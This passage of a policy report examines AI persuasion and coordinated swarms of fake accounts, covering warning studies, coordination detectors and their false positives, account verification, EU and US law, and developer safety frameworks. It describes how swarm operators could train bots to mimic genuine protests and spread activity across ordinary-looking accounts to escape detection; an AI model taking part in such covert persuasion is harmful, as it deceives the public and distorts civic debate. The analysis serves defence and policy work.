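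The pooled reduction was small in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But the percentage may understate the protection. The AI nearly always argued against a participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. Some of the measured shift may therefore not be persuasion. If people move 8 points without a warning, and 2 of those points are this kind of drift, a warning that cuts the movement to 4 points halves the total shift but removes 4 of the 6 points of real persuasion, or two-thirds.

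The two studies' findings may be compatible. One suggests that people need to know a chatbot's aim and the other that a general warning is enough, but the general warning also included the point that a chatbot might be trying to persuade people, which the plain AI label did not.

A general warning could help against covert use. An operator who wants to deceive people won't display an honest notice, but a school or a chatbot company could warn people without the operator's help. However, Orchinik and Rand showed the warning just before the conversation, and nobody has tested whether people are still on guard months later. A warning might also make people resist accurate corrections, such as those that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

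Neither study tested protection against groups of fake accounts. People who have learned to distrust chatbots may still believe that thirty accounts on a gardening forum belong to thirty different people.

### Defences against fake crowds

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination instead of judging what posts say. Software would continuously scan for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely linked to be chance, and outsiders would audit the software. Users could also turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm.

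People in real movements also coordinate, joining a protest in a burst, sharing slogans and posting at the same time. Suppose a platform sees 1,000 such bursts, 50 of them swarms. A detector that catches 90 per cent of swarms and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of genuine movements will flag 45 swarms and about 48 genuine movements. Deleting everything it flags would silence more movements than swarms, and make the movements' views look rarer than they are. Operators can make the problem worse by training swarms to imitate real protests. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to tell users promptly when software has flagged their accounts, and to give them a way to correct mistakes.

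Another proposal is to verify that an account belongs to a real person. In one version, an organisation checks once that someone is a real person and issues them a cryptographic credential. If each person could get only one, nobody could pose as a thousand citizens. The platform can verify the credential without learning the person's name, so a dissident could still post anonymously.

Millions of people lack the identity documents needed to verify an account, and fingerprint or face checks create privacy risks. A dissident also has to trust that the organisation verifying them won't keep a record that the government can seize. Criminals can hijack verified accounts, and the owners could rent them out or paste in AI-written posts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking accounts from time to time and charging a token fee. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $12,000 a year, which might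 stop a hobbyist but would hardly deter a government.

Outside researchers also need platform data to tell whether these measures work. The proposal is to give vetted researchers access while protecting users' privacy, and to set up a network of universities and charities to publish verified reports of swarms. Platforms have reason to resist because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that all platforms have withdrawn from a European commitment to fund an independent body for researchers' access to data.

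### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding, break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
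- these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, so that they decide differently
- the result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A swarm posing as citizens is plainly deceptive, but its harm would be hard to show. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists financial, physical and psychological harm, and notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. A shift in what people feel able to say does not fit easily into any of these categories.

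The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are talking to a machine. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* add that organisations using AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amendments also postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence elections or how people vote, to 2 December 2027.

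A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires adverts to show who paid for them, how much they cost and, if they were targeted, which audience the advertiser chose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to target them online and can't profile people by sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. The required disclosures are similar to the disclosure of aims that worked in the British experiment, but the regulation does not govern chatbots.

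It also led Meta to withdraw all political, electoral and social issue adverts in the EU. The company called the requirements "unworkable" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). Google had announced a similar step in November 2024, according to an opinion piece in Euronews (2025), which argues that think tanks and charities suffer too. Ordinary posts are still allowed, so an operator with a thousand free accounts is unaffected, but an organisation that wants to promote an unpopular policy openly has lost a way to reach people.

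The United States had no federal rule on AI in political adverts as of June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but more than 30 states had passed laws. Most require disclosure. California, for example, makes political committees state when AI has generated or substantially altered an advert. Minnesota bans unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if they are intended to injure the candidate or influence the election, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains. Many of these laws apply only near an election. The R Street Institute considers outright bans legally vulnerable after a court decision on a Californian law. Rules about adverts and deepfakes also barely apply to a chatbot's arguments or a crowd of accounts that post only text.

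### Why a slight lean in a writing tool is lawful

Suppose a tool for polishing posts makes users' posts sound slightly more supportive of nuclear power, without its maker intending it. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that European law would probably permit this.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation could apply even if the tool's maker didn't intend to manipulate anyone. But the ban excludes minor influences and requires significant harm, and one slightly warmer post harms nobody. The Act's high-risk rules will cover systems *intended* to influence votes, and this tool isn't intended to do that.

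The transparency duties don't address this effect either. The marking rule exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the text, such as grammar checks, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A tool that rewrites whole sentences may fall outside that exemption, but the mark would show only that AI had altered the post, not which way it had shifted the opinion expressed. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes have no duty to disclose it.

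Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether this includes testing for bias in edited text. The most promising law may be the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to civic discourse and elections. A court would first need evidence that biased editing creates such a risk, and so far that evidence comes from simulations. Neither the political advertising rules nor the American state laws on campaign adverts apply, because an ordinary user's post isn't an advert.

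All these laws require a bad actor, a false statement or an injured person. But a lean too small to matter in any one post can add up as it spreads through a network. A law could require large platforms to run a fixed set of posts through their editing tools and publish how far the edits shift the posts' stance on each topic. Banning any lean would be impractical because people would disagree about what counts as a neutral edit.

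### Developers' own rules

AI companies have taken different approaches to persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards.

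Google DeepMind's threshold concerns large changes in belief that lead to severe harm, so a slight slant in a writing tool would fall below it. OpenAI's approach depends on noticing misuse, which is harder when an operator spreads its activity across many ordinary-looking accounts. Schroeder and colleagues want developers to submit their models to standard persuasion tests, which would at least let outsiders compare them.

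Company rules also can't bind someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. The *Levers* experiments showed that even a small model of this kind can be highly persuasive.
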